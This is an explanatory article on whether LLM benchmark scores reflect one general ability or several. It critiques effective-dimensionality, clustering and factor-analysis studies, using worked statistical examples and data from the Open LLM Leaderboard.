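Python and Java are closest, at a distance of 1 − 0.84 = 0.16, so they merge first. Parallel calls are 0.40 from Python and 0.50 from Java, an average of 0.45 from the merged group. Abstaining, which means calling no function when none fits, is 0.30 from Python and 0.40 from Java, an average of 0.35, so it joins the group next. Parallel calls join last, at a distance of 0.57.

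The procedure continues until only one group is left, unless someone chooses a cut-off distance at which to stop. Here, a cut-off of 0.3 leaves three groups, 0.4 leaves two, and 0.6 leaves one. *BenchScope* does not report the cut-off that produced its seven groups.

In the invented example, abstaining is grouped with the two categories it correlates most negatively with, because |r| treats any strong relationship as closeness. A model that calls functions too eagerly might do well on simple calls and badly on abstaining, and averaging the two scores would hide the weakness. With a distance of 1 − r, abstaining would join last, at 1.5. Sha and Zhao advise benchmark maintainers to keep scores with strong negative correlations because they are complementary, which fits 1 − r better than the distance they used. Single-factor models have a similar problem. *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item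 Parameters for Large Language Models* (2026) notes that such a model can fit exam questions closely even if some of them load negatively.

The seven groups in the real data are as follows.

| Group | Categories |
|---|---|
| Choosing and combining several functions | 6 |
| Conversations over several turns | 5 |
| Simple calls in Python, Java and JavaScript | 3 |
| Web search | 2 |
| Sensitivity to format | 1 |
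| Irrelevance detection | 1 |
| Live irrelevance | 1 |

The list accounts for only 19 of the 20 categories. Using |r| does not seem to have merged the most obvious opposites, since live irrelevance correlates negatively with most categories and still has its own group. But the two irrelevance categories are in separate groups even though both test abstaining. According to the *Bielik 11B v2 Technical Report* (2025), which describes a family of Polish language models, the live part of BFCL comes from users and the rest from experts. The source of the questions, or noise, may therefore have separated the two categories.

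The strongest reason to merge the three simple categories is that they pose the same kind of task in three programming languages. *BenchScope* describes them as testing one underlying skill because they correlate at up to 0.84. But elsewhere it recommends flagging two scores as redundant only when their correlation is above 0.9.

Across 1,000 individual questions and the same 109 models, effective dimensionality is 1.5, and the first component accounts for 81% of the variance. This and the clustering result can both be true of the same benchmark, because clustering counts a group however little variance it accounts for, whereas effective dimensionality gives small components almost no weight. Parallel analysis keeps three components, and the Kaiser rule, which keeps every component larger than average, keeps eight.

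An effective dimensionality of 1.5 implies that two single questions typically correlate at about 0.8, which is remarkably high for yes/no results. Whole categories of simple calls correlate about as strongly, though their correlations should be higher because averaging many questions removes noise. One possible explanation is that most of the thousand questions come from a few similar categories. Another is that some models fail nearly everything and others pass nearly everything, which would produce high correlations between single questions even if the rankings within each group of models were fairly inconsistent.

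### Exam subjects: does 0.95 mean one ability?

MMLU-Pro has 12,032 multiple-choice questions, most with ten options, in 14 subjects from law to physics. *BenchScope* reports a mean correlation of 0.95 between subjects, and a correlation of 0.99 between mathematics and physics. The simplified formula gives 14 / (1 + 13 × 0.95²) = 1.1, which matches the published effective dimensionality. Sha and Zhao conclude that for current models the subjects measure "a single latent ability (general knowledge retrieval)", which is a claim about both how many abilities there are and what the ability is.

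The correlations are not evidence for the name "knowledge retrieval", and other findings suggest it would describe MMLU better than MMLU-Pro. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) built MMLU-Pro to require more reasoning than MMLU, which they considered mostly a test of knowledge. Letting GPT-4o reason step by step before answering raised its MMLU-Pro score from 53.5% to 72.6%, but raised its MMLU score by only 1.5 points. When experts examined 120 of GPT-4o's errors on MMLU-Pro, they attributed 39% to flawed reasoning, 35% to missing knowledge and 12% to calculation.

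Specialised models count against the claim that there is only one ability. In Wang and colleagues' results, InternMath-20B-Plus, a model built for mathematics, has nearly the same total as Cohere's general-purpose Command R.

| Model | Overall | Mathematics | Physics | History | Law |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternMath-20B-Plus | 37.1 | 56.1 | 24.0 | 20.5 | 15.2 |
| Command R | 37.9 | 26.3 | 28.3 | 47.5 | 34.0 |

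InternMath leads by 30 points in mathematics but trails by four in physics, although the two subjects supposedly test almost the same skill. A single score would be a poor guide for someone choosing a model for legal work.

Two such models are enough to change the correlations. Across all 34 models for which Wang and colleagues publish subject scores, Spearman's correlation is 0.80 between mathematics and physics, compared with 0.92 between physics and law. Without InternMath-20B-Plus and its smaller version, the correlation between mathematics and physics is also 0.92. The 0.99 in *BenchScope* comes from a different set of models and may be accurate for that set, but the correlation between the two subjects depends on which models are included.

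Subject scores could correlate perfectly and still depend on two separate abilities. Suppose every subject score were half calculation and half recall, and the two skills varied independently across models. All 14 subjects would rank the models identically because each would contain the same mixture, and the effective dimensionality would be 1. To find the two skills, researchers would have to sort the questions by the skill they require instead of by subject.

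*What Does MMLU Actually Measure?*, a study of the older benchmark, comes closer to such a test, although it still sorts questions by subject. Paquin and Jain (2026) fitted a statistical model with one ability for science and mathematics and another for everything else. The two abilities correlated at 0.965 across 1,000 language models. Even so, the two-ability model was better than a one-ability model at predicting unseen answers, and none of 200 checks with matched test lengths gave a noise-corrected correlation of 1. For 83.5% of the language models, the two abilities were within a quarter of a standard deviation of each other. A few differed much more, such as Qwen2-72B, which was stronger in science and mathematics by 0.88 standard deviations.

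These results better fit a weaker reading, that the models in the sample improved in all subjects together. Overall scores for Wang and colleagues' models range from 15.9% (Gemma-2B) to 72.6% (GPT-4o), a spread wide enough to produce high correlations by itself. On MMLU, Xie, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Benchmarking via Representation Multi-task Learning*, found a median correlation of 0.916 among 56 subjects across 4,272 models, with a range from 0.489 to 0.991. They keep the subjects separate and use the correlations to make each subject's score more stable, since one subject has only 91 questions and a model's results in other subjects help to estimate its ability there.

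### Coding tasks: 29 dimensions under one label

BigCodeBench contains 1,140 programming tasks, all described as practical coding. Across 153 models, *BenchScope* estimates its effective dimensionality at 28.9, and only a variant of the same benchmark has a higher value in the paper's main analysis. Sha and Zhao take this as a sign that category counts are an unreliable guide to breadth. Across the twelve benchmarks with a stated list of task types, the correlation between the number of types and effective dimensionality is −0.04. They warn that this result is fragile, since removing BigCodeBench alone raises the correlation to 0.96.

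Varying the tasks' topics barely changed the effective dimensionality, which was about 18 for a hundred tasks that all use pandas, a data analysis library, and about 19 for a hundred tasks spread over seven libraries. Choosing the hundred tasks with the most similar patterns of success lowered it to about 10. The libraries used, difficulty and solution length together explained only 10.6% of the variation in how strongly pairs of tasks correlate. Sha and Zhao attribute the remaining 89% to the tasks' logical structure, but they did not measure it, and noise would also leave variation unexplained.

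One general ability plus noise would give BigCodeBench an effective dimensionality of about 31, slightly more than the 28.9 observed. Effective dimensionality is 1 divided by the sum of the components' squared shares of the variance. For a table of random results with T tasks and N models, *BenchScope* gives an expected value of TN/(T + N), which is 134.9 for BigCodeBench. The real table is far from random, since its first component accounts for 16.5% of the variance. That component contributes 0.165² = 0.0272 to the sum. If the other 83.5% were all noise, it would contribute 0.835² / 134.9 = 0.0052. The sum would then be 0.0324, and 1/0.0324 is about 31.

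The same calculation works for other benchmarks in *BenchScope*. SWE-bench Verified tests whether AI agents can fix reported problems in real software projects, and LiveBench is a broad test whose makers regularly replace its questions.

| Benchmark | Questions × models | Share of first component | Reported effective dimensionality | Expected from one component plus noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigCodeBench | 1,140 × 153 | 16.5% | 28.9 | 30.9 |
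| SWE-bench Verified | 500 × 134 | 34.4% | 7.9 | 8.2 |
| MMLU-Pro | 12,257 × 47 | 36.4% | 6.8 | 7.1 |
| LiveBench | 494 × 195 | 33.5% | 5.9 | 8.7 |
| BFCL | 1,000 × 109 | 81.0% | 1.5 | 1.5 |

For four of the five benchmarks, the size of the first component predicts the reported effective dimensionality almost exactly. LiveBench's is lower than predicted, which means the variance outside the first component is concentrated in a few directions, as it would be if there were further skills. High effective dimensionality at the level of questions can thus reflect noise, and real additional structure can lower it. The ranking of benchmarks is still informative, but it mainly reflects how strongly one component dominates each benchmark. When Sha and Zhao cut the tables to the same size, BigCodeBench scored 19.7, SWE-bench 7.5 and BFCL 1.5.

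Sha and Zhao also compared BigCodeBench's components with those in 100 shuffled copies of the table, and eight were larger than chance would explain. The first was twelve times the size of its shuffled counterpart, but the eighth was only 3% larger. They then split the models randomly into two halves 50 times and compared the components found in each half. The first component matched well, with an average correlation of 0.86, and the second matched moderately, at 0.69. From the third component onwards, the correlations were below 0.5.

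That leaves one or two components that do not depend much on which models are included. The second has a plausible meaning, since it separates models specialised in code from general-purpose ones. The failure of the later components is weaker evidence against further skills than it looks. The third accounts for 2.2% of the variance and the ninth for 1.2%, and a slightly different set of models can reorder or mix components so close in size. Each half also contained only about 76 models.

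### Yes/no answers and averages

Analyzing questions individually inflates the measured number of dimensions even without noise. Suppose that 100 models differ in just one ability, and that three questions require different amounts of it. The best 80 models answer the first question correctly, the best 50 the second and the best 20 the third. The first and third questions then correlate at only 0.25, because 60 models pass the first and fail the third. The other two pairs correlate at 0.5. The mean squared correlation is 0.1875, so the effective dimensionality is 3 / (1 + 2 × 0.1875), or about 2.2, although one ability determined every answer.

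Tetrachoric correlations correct for yes-or-no results by estimating how strongly two questions would correlate if their results were continuous. For BigCodeBench, they reduce the effective dimensionality from 29 to about 16. *BenchScope* also tested effective dimensionality on simulated results with a known number of abilities, from 1 to 20. The measure ranked the simulations by number of abilities almost perfectly but overestimated the number by a factor of 1.5 to 8, and the error was greatest when there were few abilities. Parallel analysis came closer to the true numbers, and on BigCodeBench it keeps nine components.

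Averaging questions into categories removes most of this inflation. A subject in MMLU-Pro has about 860 questions on average, so chance errors largely cancel, and easy and hard questions combine into a smooth scale. That helps explain why the benchmark has 6.8 effective dimensions when calculated by question but only 1.1 by subject. But averaging also removes any real difference between skills mixed within a subject.

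In BFCL, averaging had the opposite effect. The second component accounts for 26% of the variance in the analysis by category but only 5% in the analysis by question. Sha and Zhao conclude that category averages exaggerate dimensionality, but this is not true of MMLU-Pro. A likelier explanation is that averaging also changes the weights. In an analysis by category, an unusual category such as live irrelevance counts as much as any other, however few questions it has. In an analysis by question, its influence depends on how many questions it has and how much their results vary. Both weightings are valid, but the first suits a reader who cares equally about every category.

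*Beyond Scores* splits subjects further, dividing MMLU-Pro's chemistry questions into 58 abilities, physics into 27 and computer science into 12. A language model produced these divisions by tagging each question under expert supervision, following each field's curriculum. For most abilities with more than ten questions, the ability estimates correlated above 0.5 with accuracy on those questions. This is evidence that the estimates track performance, but it doesn't show whether the 58 chemistry abilities vary separately from one another.

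### A different set of models

Even with the same questions and method, the number of dimensions depends on which models are tested. Reducing BigCodeBench from 153 models to 10 lowers its effective dimensionality from 29 to 7, since a table can't have more dimensions than it has models. Selecting only strong models can raise the number. Wang (2026), in *The Evaluation Blind Spot*, applied the formula to the seven categories of LiveBench and obtained 2.63 for all 37 models but 4.74 for the top half. Correlations tend to be lower among models of similar strength, which raises the effective dimensionality. With only 19 models in the top half, some of the increase may be due to chance.

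The number of measured dimensions also changes as developers release new models. On SWE-bench Verified, effective dimensionality fell as agents solved more of the tasks. Sha and Zhao found no decline on 70 tasks whose variance had barely changed, so much of the overall decline came from tasks that nearly every agent could now solve. The benchmark's second component separates agents from before and after the start of 2025, and it may reflect differences in how developers built the two generations more than two skills in the tasks. Adding one early agent to the later ones raised the effective dimensionality in 86% of trials.

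## Factor analyses that found three abilities, one ability and eight

Effective dimensionality measures the number of dimensions but doesn't identify them. Exploratory factor analysis estimates how strongly each test relates to each of a few factors, and researchers then name each factor after the tests most strongly related to it. Between 2023 and 2026, different teams using this method found three abilities, one ability and eight abilities. The teams studied different models and tests, and they also made choices that the scores alone could not determine.

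### The model behind the loadings

The rule that two tests correlate at the product of their loadings holds only for a single factor. The general formula allows for several:

Σ = ΛΦΛᵀ + Ψ

Σ is the table of correlations between the tests. Λ contains the loadings, with one row per test and one column per factor, and Λᵀ is Λ with its rows and columns swapped. Φ contains the correlations between the factors. Ψ contains each test's unique variance, which comes from noise and from anything that only that test measures. If the factors are uncorrelated, the correlation between two tests is the product of their loadings on the first factor, plus the product of their loadings on the second, and so on.

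An analyst calculates Σ from the scores, chooses the number of factors, and has a program search for the loadings that reproduce Σ most closely. *From Benchmarks to Skills* (Maimon, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes one such search, principal axis factoring. The program first estimates how much of each test's variance is shared with the other tests, and replaces the 1s on the diagonal of the correlation table with these estimates. It then extracts the largest components of the altered table and converts them into loadings. The sum of a test's squared loadings gives a better estimate of its shared variance, and the program repeats the cycle with the new estimates until they stop changing.

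Infinitely many other sets of loadings fit as well as the resulting one. Suppose that algebra and geometry scores correlate at 0.65, history and law scores also correlate at 0.65, and every pair from different fields correlates at 0.33. Each column below gives the loadings on a first and a second factor.

| | Version A | Version B | Version C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra and Geometry | 0.70, 0.40 | 0.78, 0.21 | 0.81, 0 |
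| History and Law | 0.70, −0.40 | 0.21, 0.78 | 0, 0.81 |
| Correlation between the factors | 0 | 0 | 0.51 |

In version A, algebra and geometry correlate at 0.70 × 0.70 + 0.40 × 0.40 = 0.65, and algebra and history at 0.70 × 0.70 − 0.40 × 0.40 = 0.33. In version B, the same two correlations are 0.78² + 0.21² = 0.65 and 2 × 0.78 × 0.21 = 0.33. In version C, algebra and history share no factor, but their factors correlate at 0.51, so the tests correlate at 0.81 × 0.51 × 0.81 = 0.33. Each test's unique variance is 0.35 in all three versions.

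Version A describes one general ability and a contrast between the two fields. Version B describes two independent abilities, each of which helps a little in the other field. Version C describes two related abilities, each of which matters in only one field. Scores from a million more models would make the correlations more precise but would not help us choose between the three versions.

Moving from one version to another is called rotation, because version B is version A with its axes turned by 45 degrees. Analysts choose a rotation that makes the loadings easy to read. Varimax keeps the factors uncorrelated and is designed to give each one a few large loadings and many small ones. Here it produces version B. Oblimin has a similar aim but lets the factors correlate, and it produces version C. The factors that are easiest to read may or may not match how the models' abilities are organised.

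Researchers also have to decide how many factors to keep. The four tests have components of size 2.31, 0.99, 0.35 and 0.35. Under the Kaiser rule, which keeps only components larger than the average of 1, the researchers would narrowly exclude the second and miss the difference between the two fields. If they added a third test in each field with the same correlations, the second component would grow to 1.31, and they would report two abilities instead of one for the same models.

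### The published results

Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023), in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, analysed 29 models on 27 tasks from HELM, a public suite of tests. The newest model dated from January 2023, so the findings are mainly of historical interest. The average correlation between tasks was 0.56. The Hull method, which stops adding factors when another would improve the fit too little to justify the added complexity, gave three factors. So did a Bayesian analysis that estimates the number of factors along with the loadings. After an oblimin rotation, which allows factors to correlate, Burnell and colleagues interpreted the three as comprehension, core language modeling (predicting the next piece of text) and reasoning.

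In 2024, Ilić and Gignac reported in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* on 591 models and 12 tests, whose scores had an average correlation of 0.73. Based on a theory of human intelligence, they expected four abilities beneath a general one: fluid reasoning, quantitative knowledge, domain knowledge, and reading and writing. The factor model they planned produced negative variances, which are impossible.

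HellaSwag, which asks for the most plausible continuation of a scene, was meant to measure fluid reasoning. But it correlates at 0.95 with Winogrande, a reading test, and at only 0.58 and 0.45 with the other two tests of fluid reasoning.

Parallel analysis then indicated a single dimension, but a one-factor model fitted the correlations poorly. Ilić and Gignac settled on a general factor, which accounts for 65.6% of the variance, and a weaker factor for the tests of knowledge and reading. They also let three pairs of tests correlate beyond what the factors explained. This model fitted well, though they had adjusted it after seeing the data.

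Two studies of other benchmarks also found one factor. Holm, Hansen and Nielsen (2024), in *Danoliteracy of Generative Large Language Models*, analysed eight Danish tests, ranging from citizenship questions to news summaries. Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, analysed 156 models on ten harder benchmarks, including Humanity's Last Exam and Terminal-Bench. Parallel analysis kept one factor, which explained 75% of the variance. The loadings run from 0.77 to 0.94, which implies an average correlation of about 0.75 between benchmarks.

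Maimon and colleagues found eight factors in the scores of 60 models on 44 tasks. They named the factors general language understanding, entailment and bias, long-document comprehension, instruction following, domain question answering, social and ethical judgment, precision and fidelity, and graduate-level reasoning.

| Study | Models | Tests | Models per test | Basis for the number of factors | Result |
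|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 | 1.1 | Hull method and Bayesian analysis | Three correlated factors |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 49 | Parallel analysis, then fit | One general and one smaller factor |
| Holm and colleagues | 83 | 8 | 10 | Kaiser rule and parallel analysis | One factor |
| Maimon and colleagues | 60 | 44 | 1.4 | Kaiser rule and 85% of variance | Eight uncorrelated factors |
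| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 | 10 | 16 | Parallel analysis | One factor |

### How rules and sample sizes affect the count

The two studies with the most factors tested few models relative to the number of estimates they needed. The three-factor analysis used 29 models and 27 tasks. It required 105 estimates, which is 81 loadings plus 27 unique variances, minus three values fixed by the choice of rotation. The eight-factor analysis required 368 estimates from 60 models and 44 tasks, while the one-factor analysis required 20 from 156 models and ten benchmarks. The three- and eight-factor studies also cover the widest range of tasks, so their extra factors could reflect real breadth, chance, or both.

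The Kaiser rule doesn't account for the number of models. In random data for 60 models and 44 unrelated tests, the largest component would have a size of a little over 3, and about 18 components would be larger than 1. Real scores share much more variance, which leaves less for chance components, so the rule kept far fewer than 18 factors here. But passing the rule is weak evidence that a factor is real. Maimon and colleagues do not report a parallel analysis of their 44 tasks.

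Their other criterion, that the factors together explain 85% of the variance, raises the number of factors. The single factor that Haznitrama and colleagues found explains 75%, so this criterion would have required at least one more.

Holm and colleagues show how much the rule matters by applying two of them to five sets of scores.

| Benchmark | Models × tests | Factors by Kaiser rule | Factors by parallel analysis |
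|---|---|---|---|
| Danoliterate (their own) | 83 × 8 | 1 | 1 |
| ScandEval, Danish part | 199 × 8 | 1 | 2 |
| ScandEval, all languages | 199 × 24 | 2 | 2 |
| HELM Lite | 90 × 10 | 2 | 2 |
| Open LLM Leaderboard | 2,859 × 6 | 1 | 2 |

The rules disagree in two of the five cases. On the Open LLM Leaderboard, the second factor accounts for only 3% of the variance. With 2,859 models, parallel analysis can detect a factor that small, but a factor can be real and still make almost no difference to the scores.

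Percentages of variance are also hard to compare. For the Danish tests, Holm and colleagues give 93% for the first factor but 75% for the first principal component. Their factor percentages seem to be shares of only the variance that the factors account for, because those for the first two factors add up to exactly 100 in three of the five sets. The 75% is a share of all the variance in the scores, as are the 66% and 75% in the two larger studies, so the Danish factor is probably not stronger than the others.

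### Which tests and which models

Factor analysis can only find abilities that the chosen tests measure. For example, the published correlations between HELM's four language modeling tasks average 0.85, but their correlations with the other 23 tasks average only 0.38. Without those four tasks, the study's overall average correlation would rise from 0.56 to about 0.62, and factor analysis could not find a language modeling factor. Later studies mostly left such tasks out, because developers now judge models by their answers rather than by how well they predict text.

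The ten benchmarks in the 2026 analysis mostly require long chains of reasoning about science, mathematics or code. Haznitrama and colleagues argue that current benchmarks largely measure the same thing, and they adapted three tests from clinical psychology. A model's combined score on these tests correlates at 0.86 with its average on standard benchmarks. But scores on one of the three, a set of visual pattern puzzles called Raven's matrices, correlate with that average at only 0.09. The puzzles may measure an ability that the single factor misses. However, the study tested only ten models, so the true correlation could be anywhere between about −0.6 and 0.7.

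The choice of models matters as much. Ilić and Gignac included models ranging from tiny ones to some with tens of billions of parameters. Scores on their US history test have a standard deviation of 31 percentage points across models, which is enough to raise most of the correlations. Maimon and colleagues used open models of 2 to 27 billion parameters and some commercial ones, and dropped models that gave too many invalid answers. That narrower range probably lowered the correlations and made further factors more likely to appear.

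Both effects also complicate comparisons with people. In human testing, the average correlation between cognitive tests is about 0.45 to 0.50, and the general factor usually accounts for 40% to 50% of the variance. Ilić and Gignac offer several reasons why their figures are higher. Their tests have a median of 300 questions, more than any person could answer without tiring, and this makes the scores very reliable. The average correlation is 0.63 instead of 0.73 among the six shortest tests. They also had no spatial tests, and a narrow set of tests inflates a general factor.

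One pair of their tests shows that scores can differ within a single subject despite a strong general factor. They divided questions from MMLU's elementary mathematics exam between two supposed abilities, quantitative reasoning and mathematical accomplishment. The two sets correlate at only 0.35, the lowest figure in the study, while European and US history correlate at 0.97. Correcting for the reported reliabilities of 0.74 and 0.87 raises 0.35 to just 0.44. The true figure may be higher, because the researchers had removed questions that did not correlate positively with the rest of their test. This tends to inflate reliability estimates, which makes the correction too small.

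### Whether the factors are stable

Burnell and colleagues got closely matching results from two methods, but they applied both to the same 29 models. They acknowledge the small sample and describe the fit as "somewhat poor". Their comparative fit index, which is 1 for a perfect fit, was 0.70. The usual minimum is 0.95, which Ilić and Gignac also applied.

A few models largely determine two of the three factors. Burnell and colleagues publish every model's score on each factor, scaled so that the mean is 0 and the standard deviation about 1. On reasoning, two versions of OpenAI's InstructGPT davinci score 3.58 and 3.11, and the next best model scores 1.04. Based on squared scores, these two closely related models contribute 78% of the variance in the reasoning factor. On language modeling, a small InstructGPT model called ada scores −4.00 and contributes 56% of the variance.

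The reasoning factor may mostly describe how two models differed from the other 27. They were the largest instruction-tuned models in the study, and they may well have reasoned better than the rest. But tests on which two models do unusually well will correlate whatever abilities the tests require. The paper doesn't report an analysis without these two models, which would show whether the factor depends on them.

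Many models on the Hugging Face website are near-copies of one another, so Ilić and Gignac removed duplicates from their initial 3,862 models with three increasingly strict methods, leaving 2,415, 1,599 and 591. The results were very similar each time, so near-copies are unlikely to have produced the general factor. However, the smaller samples are subsets of the largest, so they are not independent replications. Haznitrama and colleagues report no stability check for their factor analysis.

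Maimon and colleagues ran the most extensive checks. They refitted the factor model five times, each time without a random 30% of the language models, and also left out each task in turn. They then measured the angles between each new set of factors and the original set, where 0° means that both span the same space. The angles stayed below 14° when they removed language models and below 2.4° when they removed a task. With six or seven factors, the angles rose to between 43° and 60°, which they take as a sign that eight is the right number.

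These checks are limited because the researchers rotated each new solution to match the original as closely as possible before comparing the two. Versions A and B in the four-test example would count as identical, because they span the same space. The small angles therefore show that eight dimensions summarise the scores in much the same way from one sample to the next, but not that varimax would pick out the same eight skills each time. All the models in each reduced sample were also in the full one, which made agreement more likely. *BenchScope* used a stricter test, comparing separate halves, and only the first two of its coding components were reasonably consistent.

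Maimon and colleagues fitted the factors to 48 earlier models and then used those factors to reconstruct the scores of up to 12 newer ones. The average error rose from 0.10 to between 0.32 and 0.42. Some increase is normal for models not used in the fitting. The researchers conclude that newer models improve within the existing structure, but an error three or four times as large could equally mean that the structure is changing.

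### Do three factors contradict one?

Three correlated factors are compatible with a general factor. In version C of the example, the two abilities correlate at 0.51. A general ability that contributes to both would explain that correlation. Each test would then load at about 0.57 on both the general factor and a factor for its own field. Two tests from the same field would correlate at 0.57² + 0.57² = 0.65 and two from different fields at 0.57² = 0.33, as before.

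The same reasoning applies to the three HELM factors. Comprehension correlates at 0.43 with language modeling and at 0.51 with reasoning, while language modeling and reasoning correlate at 0.22. If a single general factor produced these correlations, each would be the product of two loadings on it. Comprehension's squared loading would be 0.43 × 0.51 / 0.22, or almost exactly 1. Language modeling would load at 0.43 and reasoning at 0.51.

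The general factor would be nearly identical to comprehension, and would account for only 18% of the variance in language modeling and 26% in reasoning. This estimate is fragile because it is based on only 29 models. The 95% confidence interval for the correlation of 0.22 runs from −0.14 to 0.53. If the correlation were 0.35, comprehension's loading would fall from 1 to 0.79.

The studies disagree about how much information is lost in a single total. When Ilić and Gignac tried two factors, the factors correlated at 0.78, so a model's score on one predicted its score on the other well. In the HELM data, a model's comprehension score predicts its language modeling much less well. Different tests and different models could both explain this. The two papers are closer on whether one factor is enough than their main findings suggest, since a single factor didn't fit the 591 models well either.

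Eight uncorrelated skills don't rule out a general ability, because varimax always produces uncorrelated factors, whatever the data. Version B has no general factor, even though every test in the example correlates positively with every other, because the rotation divided the general ability between the two fields. Maimon and colleagues may have divided a general factor among eight skills in the same way. Rotating the same data obliquely and checking the correlations between the factors would help to settle this.

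### Naming the factors

A factor analysis produces columns of numbers, and people or, increasingly, language models name the factors. Before the analysis, Burnell labelled each HELM task with the main ability it seemed to test. Many tasks loaded on the factors their labels suggested, which gives the names some support. The highest loadings on the reasoning factor include grade-school mathematics (0.96) and pattern puzzles (0.88).

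Other loadings fit the reasoning label badly. Classifying online comments as toxic loads on the factor at 0.83, and a test of social bias loads at 1.01. A comparison of 56 benchmarks found a similar pattern. Yet the two deductive reasoning tasks load at only 0.40 and 0.28. Burnell and colleagues suggest that the factor may represent inductive reasoning specifically. That is a reasonable hypothesis, but the loadings it was based on can't also confirm it. Testing it would require writing new inductive and deductive tests, predicting their loadings, and giving them to other models.

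The "language modeling" factor could partly reflect a shared scoring method. At least three of the four tasks that define it are scored on how well a model predicts text, not on whether it gives a correct answer.

Maimon and colleagues asked two language models to name each factor from its highest-loading tasks and short descriptions of them. Different prompts led to the same interpretations, so the naming is consistent, but the models could both be wrong. Some of the names don't match their tasks well. The task with the highest loading on "domain question answering" is BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions about Wikipedia passages. MMLU, which covers 57 exam subjects, loads at 0.64 on "entailment and bias". No task loads above 0.38 on "social and ethical judgment", so that factor explains at most 14% of the variance in any one task. When the same team analysed a benchmark for text embeddings,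 one factor exceeded the threshold from random data, but they could not identify a theme for it.

The rankings raise further doubts about the factor names. Pythia-Chat-7B, a small open model, ranks first in "graduate-level reasoning". Because the eight factors are uncorrelated by design, a score on one excludes performance explained by the other seven. A modest model can therefore rank first by doing better on these tasks than the rest of its results would predict. A reader who took the name literally would wrongly conclude that Pythia-Chat-7B was the best model at graduate-level reasoning.

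Evidence from outside the analysis is more useful. Maimon and colleagues compared their factors with Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two anonymous answers. Across 13 models, the average of the eight factors correlates with the Arena ranking at 0.73. A plain average of the task scores correlates more strongly, at about 0.86, and scores on a single task, HotpotQA, correlate at 0.97. The Arena results therefore give no reason to prefer the factors to the raw scores.

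"Entailment and bias" correlates with the Arena ranking at −0.81. The paper suggests that voters dislike the cautious answers of models that are strong in this skill. The factor may instead separate older models from newer ones rather than measure a skill, since the models that lead on it, Falcon-7B-Instruct and two versions of Koala, are small early chatbots.

The best outside evidence that the HELM factors are separate comes from instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests. Instruction-tuned models score lower on the language modeling factor (a correlation of −0.50) and higher on the reasoning factor (0.44). It makes sense that this training would make a model worse at predicting text, and the opposite signs suggest that the two factors measure different things. But the instruction-tuned group includes the davinci and ada models that dominate these factors, so the correlations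 partly repeat the evidence from the factor analysis. Comparing each model with its own version before instruction tuning would be more convincing.

Finding a single strong factor doesn't establish what it measures. Ilić and Gignac called theirs "artificial general ability" rather than "intelligence", in part because their tests were all verbal. Another reason was an argument Gignac and Szodorai had made earlier in 2024, that intelligence means solving problems that are new to the solver, and that models trained on enormous amounts of text may be showing achievement or expertise instead. Scores would correlate positively across tests whether some models had been trained on more of every subject or were better at working things out, and Ilić and Gignac leave open which explanation is right. Model size is a third possible explanation, since larger models scored higher on the general factor.

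## The Open LLM Leaderboard: model size, shared base models and benchmark labels

Larger models do better on nearly every test, so size alone could produce a strong general factor even if the tests required unrelated skills. The Open LLM Leaderboard is useful for checking this because it lists models' sizes alongside their scores. Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, ran the leaderboard until March 2025. A model's size usually means its number of parameters, the values that training adjusts. The leaderboard's second version covers 4,576 models, from under 1 billion to over 140 billion parameters.

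The leaderboard tested the models on six benchmarks and published their answers to individual questions. In *AI Cartography*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) counted nearly 88 million of these answers.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Questions | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | Following checkable instructions | 531 | 42% |
| BIG-Bench Hard (BBH) | Varied reasoning puzzles | 5,758 | 49% |
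| MATH | Hard competition problems | 686 | 12% |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science | 1,192 | 30% |
| MuSR | Reasoning about short narratives | 712 | 43% |
| MMLU-Pro | Exam subjects | 11,864 | 34% |

### How size creates a correlation

Suppose that scores in two categories both depend on model size, and otherwise on things that have nothing to do with each other:

score A = 0.9 × size + remainder A

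score B = 0.9 × size + remainder B

If size and both scores have a standard deviation of 1, each score correlates with size at 0.9. The scores have nothing else in common, so they correlate with each other at 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. The same rule applies to any two tests that load on a single factor, which here is size. A reader who saw only the 0.81 might well merge the two categories.

A partial correlation estimates how closely the two scores would agree among models of the same size, S:

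partial r = (r_AB − r_AS × r_BS) / √((1 − r_AS²)(1 − r_BS²))

The numerator subtracts the correlation that size alone produces, and the denominator rescales the result to the variance that size doesn't explain. In the example, the numerator is 0.81 − 0.81 = 0. If the observed correlation were 0.90, the partial correlation would be 0.09/0.19, or 0.47. Predicting each score from size and correlating the prediction errors gives the same answer.

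The formula removes only the effect of size that the chosen measure captures, and parameter count is a rough measure because developers may train two models with the same number of parameters on very different amounts of text. Suppose that both scores depend on the scale of training, as above, and that parameter count correlates with that scale at 0.8. Each score then correlates with parameter count at 0.72, and the partial correlation is (0.81 − 0.518) / (1 − 0.518) = 0.61. The two categories in this example share only scale, so a correlation that remains after controlling for parameter count does not prove that they share a skill.

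### Nineteen subtasks with size removed

Kearns applied this kind of control to 19 subtasks of BBH, using the 4,395 models with complete results. Before the control, the average Spearman correlation between subtasks was 0.64. The highest was 0.93, between two tasks that involve looking up attributes in a list of objects. The lowest was 0.11, between judging statements about sports and working out who is lying.

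Kearns then predicted each subtask's scores from the logarithm of parameter count, using an S-shaped curve that starts at the guessing rate. Size explained between 12% and 52% of the variance, depending on the subtask. The prediction errors for different subtasks had an average correlation of 0.48, though a few pairs had slightly negative correlations.

Size therefore explains some of the correlation between subtasks, but much of it remains. Even two subtasks with the strongest link to size would correlate at only about 0.52 if size were the only cause, which is below the observed average. Controlling for size reduces the first principal component's share of the variance from 62% (11.70 of 19) to 49% (9.34 of 19). Differences in training data or a shared ability could explain part of the rest.

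Kearns next built size into a factor model, called the structured capabilities model. Ordinary factor analysis has only the second of these two equations:

capability = weight × log(size) + remainder

score = loadings × capabilities + error

In the structured model, an LLM's size affects its capabilities, which in turn affect its scores. Kearns also replaced each score with log((score − guessing rate) / (1 − score)), because performance rises nonlinearly with size. On a task with two options, scores of 75%, 85% and 95% become 0, 0.85 and 2.20, so a ten-point gain produces a larger increase near 100%.

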